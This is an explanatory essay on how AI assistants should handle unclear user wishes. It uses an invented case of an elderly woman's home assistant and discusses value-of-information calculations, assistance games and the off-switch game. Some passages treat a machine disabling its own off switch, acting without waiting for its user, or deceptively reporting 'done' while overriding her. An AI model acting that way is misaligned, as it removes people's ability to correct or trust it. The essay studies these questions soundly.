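# Who decides when a device acting for someone is unsure what that person wants?

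## What does it mean for a device to act for someone without knowing what they want?

A device acts for a person when it does things on that person's behalf, such as booking and cancelling appointments, answering messages, or ordering food or medicine. Home assistants, care robots and software agents all do this to some degree. The idea goes back at least to 1999, when Philips Research proposed "ambient intelligence", a vision of homes full of networked objects that respond to the people in them without waiting for commands. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, raised an early doubt that objects could guess what people want without frequently being wrong, because people often have trouble working out what they want and their wants change over time. Preference uncertainty means that the device does not know what the person wants, or that the person has no settled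 wish.

In an invented case, Ruth is 79 and has a home assistant that her daughter Anna bought and set up. It manages Ruth's calendar, messages and medicine orders. On Tuesday Ruth tells it, "Cancel Thursday." She has lunch with a friend and an appointment at the memory clinic that day, and she may mean either or both.

Ruth is the user, the person in whose life the device acts, although she neither bought it nor set it up. Anna is her caretaker, meaning any relative, friend or professional who looks after the user and may also instruct the device. The maker is the company that built the device and set its default behaviour. A principal is someone the device acts for and whose instructions it takes into account. Ruth is surely a principal, but whether Anna is one too is part of the problem. The friend is a bystander, because the decision affects her but the device does not act for her.

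### Who could decide

If Ruth decides, the device asks her which appointment she means and follows her answer. She keeps control of her week, but she is interrupted and may answer without remembering what the clinic visit is for. If her daughter Anna decides, the device forwards the question to Anna, who probably keeps the clinic appointment. That might well be better for Ruth's health, but it also means that Anna is acting on a remark Ruth made in her own kitchen, perhaps without Ruth knowing.

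This arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it. Brey noted that designers tend to picture a single user who also owns the device, which is often false. *Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which household members kept their existing levels of authority when using a smart speaker. If Anna already handles her mother's paperwork, the assistant she configured will probably fit the same pattern.

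If the device decides, it estimates which interpretation is most likely and acts on it. This is quick and may usually be right, but when it is wrong, Ruth loses her place at the clinic or her friend sits alone in a restaurant.

The maker decides in advance for every customer, for example by setting a default under which the device never cancels a medical appointment without a second confirmation. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) says that a developer also keeps control of an assistant's behaviour, memory and thresholds for intervening while people use it. So even when the device asks Ruth, it is following a setting that the maker chose and can revise. Lange argues that makers therefore owe users the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that a trustee owes a beneficiary. Brey's essay gives a reason to want such duties, since he expected some smart objects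 to refuse actions that might expose the manufacturer to a lawsuit. A maker worried about being sued over missed diagnoses could make clinic appointments very hard to cancel, whatever Ruth wanted. However, Lange's account covers only one user and one maker, and he leaves conflicts between users for later work.

The people affected could also decide together. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2024) treats alignment (getting an AI system to act on the right goals) as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. It favours balancing them by principles that come out of a fair process of social deliberation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that assistants should follow standards suited to their social role, which all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree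 on. Such a process could plausibly produce a general rule about how home assistants handle medical appointments. It is hard to imagine anyone using it to decide about a single Thursday, though Ruth, Anna and the clinic could certainly talk. Anna also fits badly into the four-party scheme. She is not the person the assistant serves, she did not build it, and "society" is too broad a category to distinguish a daughter who has the account password from anyone else.

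### Four ways a wish can be unclear

What a decider has to do depends on why the wish is unclear, and "cancel Thursday" could be unclear for quite different reasons.

Ruth may know that she means the lunch and just not have said so, in which case the device can find out by asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deals with this kind of omission, and with how much of the missing intent an assistant can recover given how much the user left out and how much interaction they will tolerate. Whether a particular question is worth the interruption is a separate calculation.

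Ruth may also have no particular appointment in mind, only a sense that Thursday looks like too much. If so, she can't answer "Which one?" *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants an essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone until they have seen one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. In the paper's model, users start with broad intents and can put into words only those they have already discovered. Naming or showing a specific possibility can help them discover more, while an open question does not. For Ruth, the device might offer to move the lunch to Friday.

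Kim and colleagues instructed two language models to help users discover their intents. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked clarifying questions, and its score for intents discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. But the users were simulated, and were designed in a way that made open questions hard to answer, so these results are more an illustration of the claim than a test of it.

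In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) did ask people, though only 25. The participants imagined shopping for a sweater and went through ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody managed all ten without help. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples, and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, which is generous because an answer given once may not last. Still, the study suggests that it might help Ruth to be reminded what the clinic visit is for and how long she would wait for another.

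A question can also help someone work out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. Because such a question helps produce the answer, its wording matters far more than when Ruth only has to report what she already knows.

A person's wishes can also change. Suppose that in the spring Ruth told the device never to let her skip the memory clinic, whatever she said later, and that she now says she means the clinic. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to help her order fast food. Asking Alice again would only confirm what she wants now.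 It wouldn't settle whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her present one.

Carroll and colleagues formalize this by giving each state of mind $\theta$ that a person might be in its own reward function $R_\theta$, which scores outcomes as the person in that state would. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy, or way of acting over time, is best under every $\theta$ that the person could reach. Better information does not remove the ambiguity, because a device could know exactly how the Ruth of last spring and the Ruth of today would each judge the outcome and still have to choose whose judgment to follow.

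Some apparent changes in what a person wants are only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get the one available kidney. Six pairs of patients came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the considerations conflicted. Choosing who gets a kidney is different from choosing one's own lunch, but the result is a reason not to treat one contrary answer as a change of mind. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, also warns that for some preferences, asking repeatedly may not make predictions more stable.

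Finally, the wish may conflict with Ruth's other wishes. She dreads the clinic and wants Thursday to herself, but she also wants to go on living in her own house, which is why she agreed to the memory tests. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and notes that it is unclear which layer to treat as authoritative. Gabriel and Keeling raise the same objection to the view that an assistant can simply follow the balance of a user's interests. They point out that a person's wishes may be incompatible with her long-term health, and that someone then needs a way to decide which comes first. If the device asks only "which one?", Ruth will probably answer with whichever wish is uppermost in her mind on Tuesday evening. Mentioning both wishes in the question at least gives her the chance to settle the conflict herself.

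### What the device could follow

Even if the device knew everything about Ruth's state of mind, it would still need a rule about which facts should guide it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates, and what the device does on Thursday depends on which one it follows.

| The device follows | Meaning | Applied to "cancel Thursday" |
|---|---|---|
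| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It clears the whole day, including any medicine delivery due on Thursday. |
| Expressed intentions | What the person meant | It works out which entry Ruth had in mind. If she has just read a message about the lunch, that is probably the lunch. |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests she prefers | If Ruth has skipped two clinic visits this year and no lunches, it cancels the clinic. |
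| Informed or ideal preferences | What the person would want if she were rational and informed | It estimates what Ruth would choose if she knew what a missed visit might cost her. |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | It keeps the clinic for the sake of her health, and perhaps the lunch too, because company is good for her. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It depends on the principle. If people may do as they wish unless they harm others, Ruth's choice stands, and the device tells the friend or the clinic in good time. |

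Each candidate has a problem. Obeying instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Intentions can rest on a mistake, and Ruth may wrongly think the clinic visit is next week. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence, because people can do the same thing for many different reasons. Ruth may have skipped the clinic because she dreaded it, because she forgot, or because the bus did not come. Gabriel also asks why revealed preferences should have any "weight or authority", since people choose badly for many reasons and learn to want less when they have had little.

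Informed preferences and interests are supposed to repair these faults by bringing in an outside standard. Someone has to say what a rational and informed Ruth would want, or what is good for her. The choice of what the device follows therefore affects who decides. Ruth makes the judgement if the device follows her intentions, but whoever defined her interests makes much of it if the device follows those. Following values can give the judgement back to Ruth if the chosen principle favours individual choice. Gabriel prefers this last approach because it can combine the others, for example by letting people direct the device within fixed limits. But it leaves open who has the right to choose the principles, and he thinks the real task is to find a fair way of choosing them.

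In their later chapter, Gabriel and Keeling tentatively propose that an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits her when she asks it to and in the way she expects. This would rule out a device that told Ruth "done" but kept the clinic appointment for her own good.

### Knowing best and having the say

Authority is the standing to settle a question, and a person can have it even when someone else knows better what Ruth wants. Anna may predict more accurately than Ruth how Ruth will feel on Friday about having missed the clinic, but that does not entitle her to rearrange her mother's week. Anna's password lets her change the device's settings, but it does not by itself give her the right to change them for this purpose.

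Brey imagines smart objects that nearly always guess correctly what people want. Even then, he suggests, people who rely on the guesses lose some freedom, because they defer to another agent's judgement, leaving the decision to it instead of acting on their own estimate. Still, people seem to hand over small decisions all the time and feel freer for it. Whether Ruth loses freedom by handing over her calendar depends largely on whether she chose to do so and can take it back.

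*Vision* distinguishes an assistant that does not know one person's preference from an assistant that knows its users want incompatible things. If Ruth wants the clinic cancelled and Anna wants it kept, learning more about what either woman wants will not settle who decides. Knowing more about a person does sometimes help settle that, most obviously when she can no longer understand the decision. Even if Ruth has the final say, the device must still find out what she decides.

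### The assistance game

The assistance game is one formal model of a device in this position. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it under the name in the paper's title. A person and a device share a goal that only the person knows at the start, and the device infers it from what the person says and does. The device shares the goal without copying the person's tastes, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

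In symbols, both players receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ now stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and revises those probabilities as it watches the human act. For Ruth, $\theta$ might have three values: "cancel the lunch", "cancel the clinic" and "cancel both". Her saying "Cancel Thursday" is evidence about which value is true. If she adds that she had better ring her friend, "cancel the lunch" becomes much more likely.

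The 2016 definition keeps $\theta$ constant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which $\theta$ can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the device cannot change what the person will want. Both versions assume that the person knows what she wants when she acts, which suits a wish that Ruth has but did not state better than one she is still forming, which they handle poorly. Both also include only one human, so Anna can appear only as part of the world around the two players. Ruth's words guide the device because they are evidence about $\theta$, and neither version has a separate term for her right to the last word.

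## When should the device ask, and when should it act?

Asking Ruth which appointment she means interrupts her, and a device that checked everything would save her little trouble. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out a way to weigh the benefit of an answer against the trouble of getting it. They called the benefit the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, with the answer than without it. The device should ask if that benefit outweighs the interruption.

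### What a question is worth

The calculation goes in five steps.

1. Give each possible wish a probability.
2. Find the action with the best average outcome under those probabilities.
3. For each answer the person might give, revise the probabilities and find the best action again.
4. Average those results according to how likely each answer is, and subtract the cost of asking.
5. Ask if the result of step 4 is higher than the result of step 2.

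In symbols, the device should ask when

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\; -\; C \;>\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

where $y$ is an answer, $a$ is an action, $U$ is how good the outcome is and $C$ is the cost of asking.

To keep Ruth's case simple, suppose that she means either the lunch or the clinic but not both, and that the outcomes have these values:

| | She means the lunch | She means the clinic |
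|---|---|---|
| Cancel the lunch | 10 | −5 |
| Cancel the clinic | −40 | 10 |
| Cancel nothing | 0 | 0 |

Say the device is 80% sure that Ruth means the lunch, perhaps because she has just read a message about it. Cancelling the lunch is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 on average. If the device asks first and she answers correctly, it cancels the right appointment, which is worth 10. Her answer adds 3, so the device should ask only if the interruption takes away less than 3.

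Now say the device is 80% sure that she means the clinic. It is as unsure as before, but a wrong guess would do far more damage. Cancelling the clinic is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, no better than leaving the calendar alone. An answer from her would still bring the value up to 10, so the device should ask if asking takes away less than 10.

The device is least sure at even odds, yet the case for asking is weaker there than when it is 80% sure of the clinic. Cancelling the lunch is worth 2.5 at even odds, so a question is worth 7.5. In Ruth's case, a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 75% sure" would make the device ask at even odds but not at 80%, where asking is worth more. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Value of Information* that confidence thresholds need retuning for every task and don't account for the stakes. Their agent weighed the expected gain from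 a question against the user's effort. In four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

Some questions are not worth asking, however unsure the device is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the device's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of any later action. Suppose the clinic rang this morning to postpone its visit. The device should then cancel the lunch whether Ruth meant the lunch or the whole day, so asking her which she meant would waste her time.

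*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this choice that needs no probabilities. For each preference the person might have, the device lists the acceptable actions. If one action is on every list, the device takes it. If every list has something on it but no action is on all of them, the device asks. If every list is empty, the device should propose relaxing a condition, because further questions about the person's preferences can't help. This would happen if Ruth wanted a new clinic date this week and the clinic had none. The rule is simple, but it would have the device ask even when it is 99% sure what the person wants and a mistake would hardly matter.

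*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same idea to test agents. The benchmark hides facts that only the person knows, and a solver computes how much each one could change the best decision. A good agent asks only about the few that matter.

### When the person can correct the device afterwards

So far the device has had only one chance to get it right. It gets a second if it cancels the lunch and tells Ruth, because she can say that she meant the clinic and it can put the lunch back. Suppose this works completely, and that objecting takes 1 off the value to Ruth, the same as answering a question. Asking first is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting first is worth 10 four times in five and 9 the fifth time, or 9.8 on average. Acting first is worth more because Ruth has to respond only when the device is wrong.

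This depends on Ruth being able to undo the mistake completely. If the device wrongly cancels the clinic, the receptionist may have given the slot away before she objects. If she gets it back half the time, acting on an 80% belief that she means the clinic is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8, compared with 9 for asking.

Ruth also has to notice the mistake, which depends partly on how the device acts. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates asking and waiting from three ways of going ahead: proceeding while asking, proceeding with a flagged assumption, and proceeding with an unflagged one. The message "I took Thursday to mean the lunch" flags the assumption and invites Ruth to correct it, while "Done" doesn't tell her that the device assumed anything.

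Correcting a device isn't always easy, either. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) asked 12 people who used language models almost daily about their frustrations, and collected 96 examples of corrections they kept having to type. One participant complained of "retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". Twelve heavy users are a small and unusual sample, but a device that needs the same correction every week takes a lot of effort to correct.

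### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combines questions and corrections in a single system called REVOIR. It adds a conversation to the assistance game. The shared reward is now how well the outcome fits the person's intent $\theta$, minus penalties for making the person read questions, write answers or receive the wrong help.

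REVOIR revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\cdot \pi^{\text{user}}(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, \theta)$$

The probability of an intent rises or falls depending on how likely a person with that intent would be to say $a_t$ (what the user just said) in the situation $s_{t-1}$. No program can list everything a person might mean, so a language model proposes a handful of intents in ordinary words (five in the question-answering task) and scores how well each fits the conversation.

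To value an action, REVOIR scores it against each of these intents, averages the scores and subtracts the action's cost. Call the result $R^{\text{act}}$. To value a question, it has a language model play the user. The model picks one of the intents and answers as a person with that intent would, and REVOIR then updates its belief and looks for the best action. Where users can object to an action, it imagines their corrections in the same way. In simplified notation,

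$$V^{\text{act}} = R^{\text{act}} + \mathbb{E}[R^{\text{act}}_{\text{after correction}} - C_{\text{correction}}]$$

$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}[V^{\text{act}}_{\text{after answer}} - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}]$$

and REVOIR asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$. When users can't object, the second term of $V^{\text{act}}$ drops out. The system looks only one question ahead, which means that it can pass over a question that would pay off only in combination with another.

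The first of the two test tasks used 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of things the asker might have meant. The baselines included answering at once, a standard prompting method called ReAct that alternates reasoning with action, and a system that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. Another was a version of REVOIR that chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, whether or not that improved the answer. When the first answer ended the conversation, these last two systems were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR did.

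The researchers then let users correct bad answers and compared the methods on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR asked fewer questions than before, and its combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for every other method. This matches Ruth's lunch example, where acting first is better because she can correct a mistake.

The second task, a benchmark called ADAPT, is closer to home assistance. In a text simulation of a household with over 230 objects, the agent does jobs such as making an omelet for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The main comparison was with a fine-tuned policy, a model given extra training in asking questions that help it imitate an assistant who already knows the preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, versus 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

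REVOIR also beat a baseline that always asked, by about 6 points, but this version had examples of users' preferences to draw on. It satisfied 59% of preferences for users who were among the examples and 56% for new users. Without any examples it satisfied 49.5–51.5%, about the same as always asking, with one eleventh of the questions. So the examples probably explain most of the lead over always asking, and good judgement about questions explains why REVOIR needed fewer of them. The researchers set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. This penalty was too small to discourage many questions, and REVOIR mostly stopped asking because it predicted no improvement from another answer.

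Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried giving ReAct more time to think by raising the effort setting on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Above the "low" setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models did much the same. The researchers suggest that the models spend the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on checking whether they have understood the request.

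All the users in these experiments were simulated by language models, and a simulated user doesn't get tired of questions unless someone programs it to. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grading of answers in 41 of 57. The researchers call testing with real users an important next step. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do the same customer-service tasks that researchers usually give to simulated users, and concludes that the simulations are unreliable stand-ins for people.

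### Looking it up instead

A device often doesn't need to ask the user about something it doesn't know. Only Ruth can say which appointment she meant, but the device can check the clinic's booking system for the next free slot. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell such cases apart. Its program samples several interpretations of what the user wants and predicts the next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, it asks the user. If it would still be unsure what to do after settling on one interpretation, it looks for facts. If both apply, it asks the user first, because which facts matter may depend on what she wants.

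In a set of 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks, 89.1% of the missing information was about the world and 10.9% was about the user. Airlines and shops depend on records and policies, so in a kitchen, a larger share of the missing information would presumably be about the user. The method outperformed earlier ones on these tasks, but with small models it completed only 28.17% of them.

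Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, makes a related distinction between doubt about the action and doubt about the request. An agent looking for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar ones, or because nobody told it the size. It should ask only in the second case. Matsnev had agents report the two doubts separately on a set of tasks, half of which had something deliberately left out. On simulated household tasks, agents that did this scored 73% higher than agents giving a single confidence rating, on a combined measure of asking when needed and only when needed.

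These reports are useful only if they are accurate, and often they aren't. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict their errors better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Overconfidence matters most when mistakes are serious. If the device puts the probability that Ruth means the clinic at 95%, it calculates that a question is worth 2.5. If such guesses are actually right 80% of the time, the question is worth at least 10.

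Looking things up takes time, and asking takes Ruth's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this trade-off for agents that share one busy person. An agent lacks a piece of information that may not be in the records, and each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain it. If the agent has nothing else to do, its best policy is to search until it has failed a certain number of times, and then ask. While it waits for the person to become free, it keeps searching until it reaches a second limit on failures, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

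In their worked example, the information is in the records with probability 0.6, and if it is there, each search finds it half the time. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1, each period of delay a penalty of 1, and answering a penalty of 1 for the person, who is free half the time. With these values, once the agent has asked, it keeps searching until five searches have failed. It asks at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

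Having other work to do can make it better for a device to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer. In one of the paper's examples, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The option of withdrawing a question can have the same effect. A sensible arrangement may therefore ask the person more questions, so it would be a mistake to judge a device only by how rarely it asks.

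When several agents have questions, which one the person should answer first depends on all of them. Suppose one question is urgent but the records probably hold the answer, and another is less urgent but the records probably don't. If these are the only two, the person should answer the urgent one first. If there is also a third that only the person can settle, it can be better to answer the less urgent question first while the agent with the urgent one searches the records. Wang and colleagues developed a method that accounts for such conflicts pair by pair, and in 864 synthetic cases it cut costs by 18–31% on average compared with three simple rules. In Ruth's house, questions about the calendar, the pharmacy order and the messages could all be waiting for her at once. But the model assumes that the person answers every question correctly, however many they have already answered.

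### How well current models choose their questions

The evidence on current models is mixed. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* tested GPT-6 Astra on 4,320 tasks, and Astra chose correctly between acting, asking and relaxing a condition in 92.57% of them. Of its 321 failures, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. Claude-5-Sonnet made the same kind of error in 468 of its 551 failures. This looks like the opposite of what REVOIR's developers found, but the prompts may account for some of the difference. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* gave models four kinds of response to choose from, three of which were interventions. When the researchers specified more precisely what a response should contain, Astra's success on matched pairs of tasks rose from 76.67% to 98.33%.

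*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated people who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks about finding information, Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said. Four models got better results when they asked, and five got worse results. The models seem to have at least as much trouble working out what to ask as when to ask it.

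A wish that a person has not formed yet is even harder to handle, because it may not be among the possibilities the device started with. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents with simulated shoppers, some of whom come to want a feature, such as carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, only when the agent mentions a product that has it. The benchmark also includes simpler cases in which shoppers leave out a preference they already have. Across both kinds of case, the best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a shopper's preferences less than 30% of the time, and prompting the models to reason about their uncertainty did not help.

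### What questions do to the people who answer them

Real people do more than supply answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone got three replies, two of which broke a condition in the brief. In one reply, for example, the lock would arrive in two weeks, although the brief required installation within one.

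People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who hadn't. They also spent less time reading the replies (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of them unchanged (60%, compared with 46%). Some of that was reasonable, because their replies matched the tastes they had just expressed, while the other group got options picked at random. But they also accepted more of the faulty replies (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted 60% of replies with a fault in a part of the plan that a question had covered, compared with 43% of replies with a fault elsewhere.

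This complicates the choice between asking first and correcting later. If the device asks Ruth whether she wants her new clinic visit in the morning or the afternoon and then books the wrong month, she may be less likely to catch the mistake because it asked. A device that counts on both her answer and her later corrections will overestimate how safe it is to ask and then act.

When an agent asks for approval too often, users may give it without reading the request. Of the 16 users of AI agents in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it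 showed a command but not its effect on the files.

If someone approves a request without reading it, their approval is hardly evidence of what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether the person can undo the action. That would help people save their attention for cases like the clinic slot.

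The basic calculation treats each question separately, so it leaves out the effect of earlier ones. A tenth question in an evening burdens Ruth more than the first, and she will probably answer it less carefully. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead gives an agent a limited number of interruptions. But it used simulated users, and it measured burden by having annotators compare conversations they had not taken part in.

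People don't always want fewer questions, either. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked with agents on software problems. They said one specially trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of cases, though they also criticised it for generic questions. They often faulted GPT-5 for asking too few. Programmers at work may tolerate more questions than a 79-year-old at supper, and none of these studies of question fatigue tested anyone like Ruth.

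### Whose answer counts

Like the assistance game, the calculation treats Ruth's answer only as evidence, which has odd results once the device allows for mistakes. Suppose again that the device is 80% sure she means the lunch, and that it expects her to name the wrong appointment one time in ten. If she answers "The clinic," Bayes' rule puts the probability that she means the clinic at 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. At that probability, cancelling the clinic is worth −5.4 and cancelling the lunch −0.4, so the device cancels nothing, even though Ruth has clearly answered its question.

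By the same reasoning, the question is barely worth asking, since its value falls from 3 to 0.1. If Anna can predict what Ruth will want by Thursday better than Ruth can, the device would do better to ask Anna, especially if she replies to messages within a minute. The calculation doesn't count bypassing Ruth as a drawback.

Someone also has to supply the numbers. The device is careful about the clinic because wrongly cancelling a visit carries a penalty of 40. If Ruth thinks missing the visit would matter no more than missing lunch, that penalty is 5, and the highest penalty for a question at which the device should still ask falls from 10 to 3. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) sets the penalty for a question equal to the benefit of getting one more preference right, and acknowledges that the ratio could be different in practice. REVOIR lets the user set the penalty for questions, but a language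 model scores the outcomes. If Anna or the maker enters the 40, their view of what matters affects how often the device asks Ruth.

One solution is to treat some answers as permission to act, as well as evidence of what the person wants. *Proactive Service Agents* proposes a record of what the device is authorized to do, separate from what it believes, so a reply can change either. Ruth's "The clinic" could then settle the matter even if the device still suspected that she meant the lunch. Some theorists hope to achieve part of this from uncertainty alone, by showing that an unsure device has reason to accept a veto. Makers also write their own approval rules. But before a reply can authorize anything, someone has to specify whether it must come from Ruth, Anna or both.

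## Does being uncertain give the device a reason to let the person decide?

Uncertainty alone might be enough to make a device accept a veto. Suppose the device is unsure whether a change to Ruth's calendar would be good for her. If it proposes the change and she refuses, her refusal is a sign that the change would have been bad for her. A device that aims only at what is good for Ruth therefore has a reason to propose the change first and abide by her answer.

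Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. They were thinking of powerful machines that might disable their own off switches because a machine can't achieve anything once it is off. But Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the model fits any situation where an agent can leave a decision to a person.

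### The off-switch game

The device moves first and has three options. It can act, which gives the person a benefit $U$ (negative if the act harms her). It can stop, which gives her 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for her to allow or refuse it. As in any assistance game, only she knows $U$, and the device tries to make the outcome as good for her as it can.

Suppose that she always judges correctly, so she allows the act if $U$ is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. Waiting then brings $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. A device that doesn't wait must choose between acting and stopping on its average estimate of $U$. The gain from waiting is

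$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The gain from waiting is never negative. For any $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of $U$ and 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the device thinks the act might help and might also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain equals the expected benefit the device would miss by stopping or the expected harm it would do by acting, whichever is smaller.

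Suppose an earlier slot opens at Ruth's clinic, and the device could move her visit to it, though she hasn't asked for this. The change is worth 10 if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, perhaps because it clashes with something she never put in the calendar.

| The device's confidence that Ruth wants the change | Act | Stop | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

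At 60% confidence, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because Ruth allows the change when she wants it and blocks it when she doesn't. At 95%, acting is worth 8.5, but waiting is still better, at 9.5. This is the value of information again, with Ruth's verdict as the answer. This time, though, the device can't discount what she says, because once it waits, her verdict decides the matter.

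Waiting is better than acting only because Ruth's decision depends on what is good for her. If a coin toss decided whether the change went ahead, a device with 95% confidence would value waiting at 4.25, half the value of acting. A device that treats its user's decisions as random therefore has a reason to act without waiting for her.

The gain from asking can also be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but even a slight drawback to asking could outweigh it.

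### When the person can be wrong

Suppose Ruth answers wrongly with probability $e$, either allowing a change she doesn't want or refusing one she does. At 60% confidence, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − $e$) − 0.4 × 20 × $e$, or 6 − 14$e$. Waiting beats stopping as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time, which is only a little better than guessing. At 95% confidence, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5$e$ and acting is worth 8.5. If Ruth is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 8.45, slightly less than acting, so the device no longer has a reason to wait.

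With these stakes, the range of confidence in which the device should wait narrows as Ruth's error rate rises:

| Ruth's error rate | Waiting is best when the device's confidence is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% and 100% |
| 10% | 18.2% and 94.7% |
| 20% | 33.3% and 88.9% |
| 30% | 46.2% and 82.4% |
| 50% | no such range |

Below the range, the device leaves the visit alone without mentioning the new slot. Above it, the device rebooks without asking.

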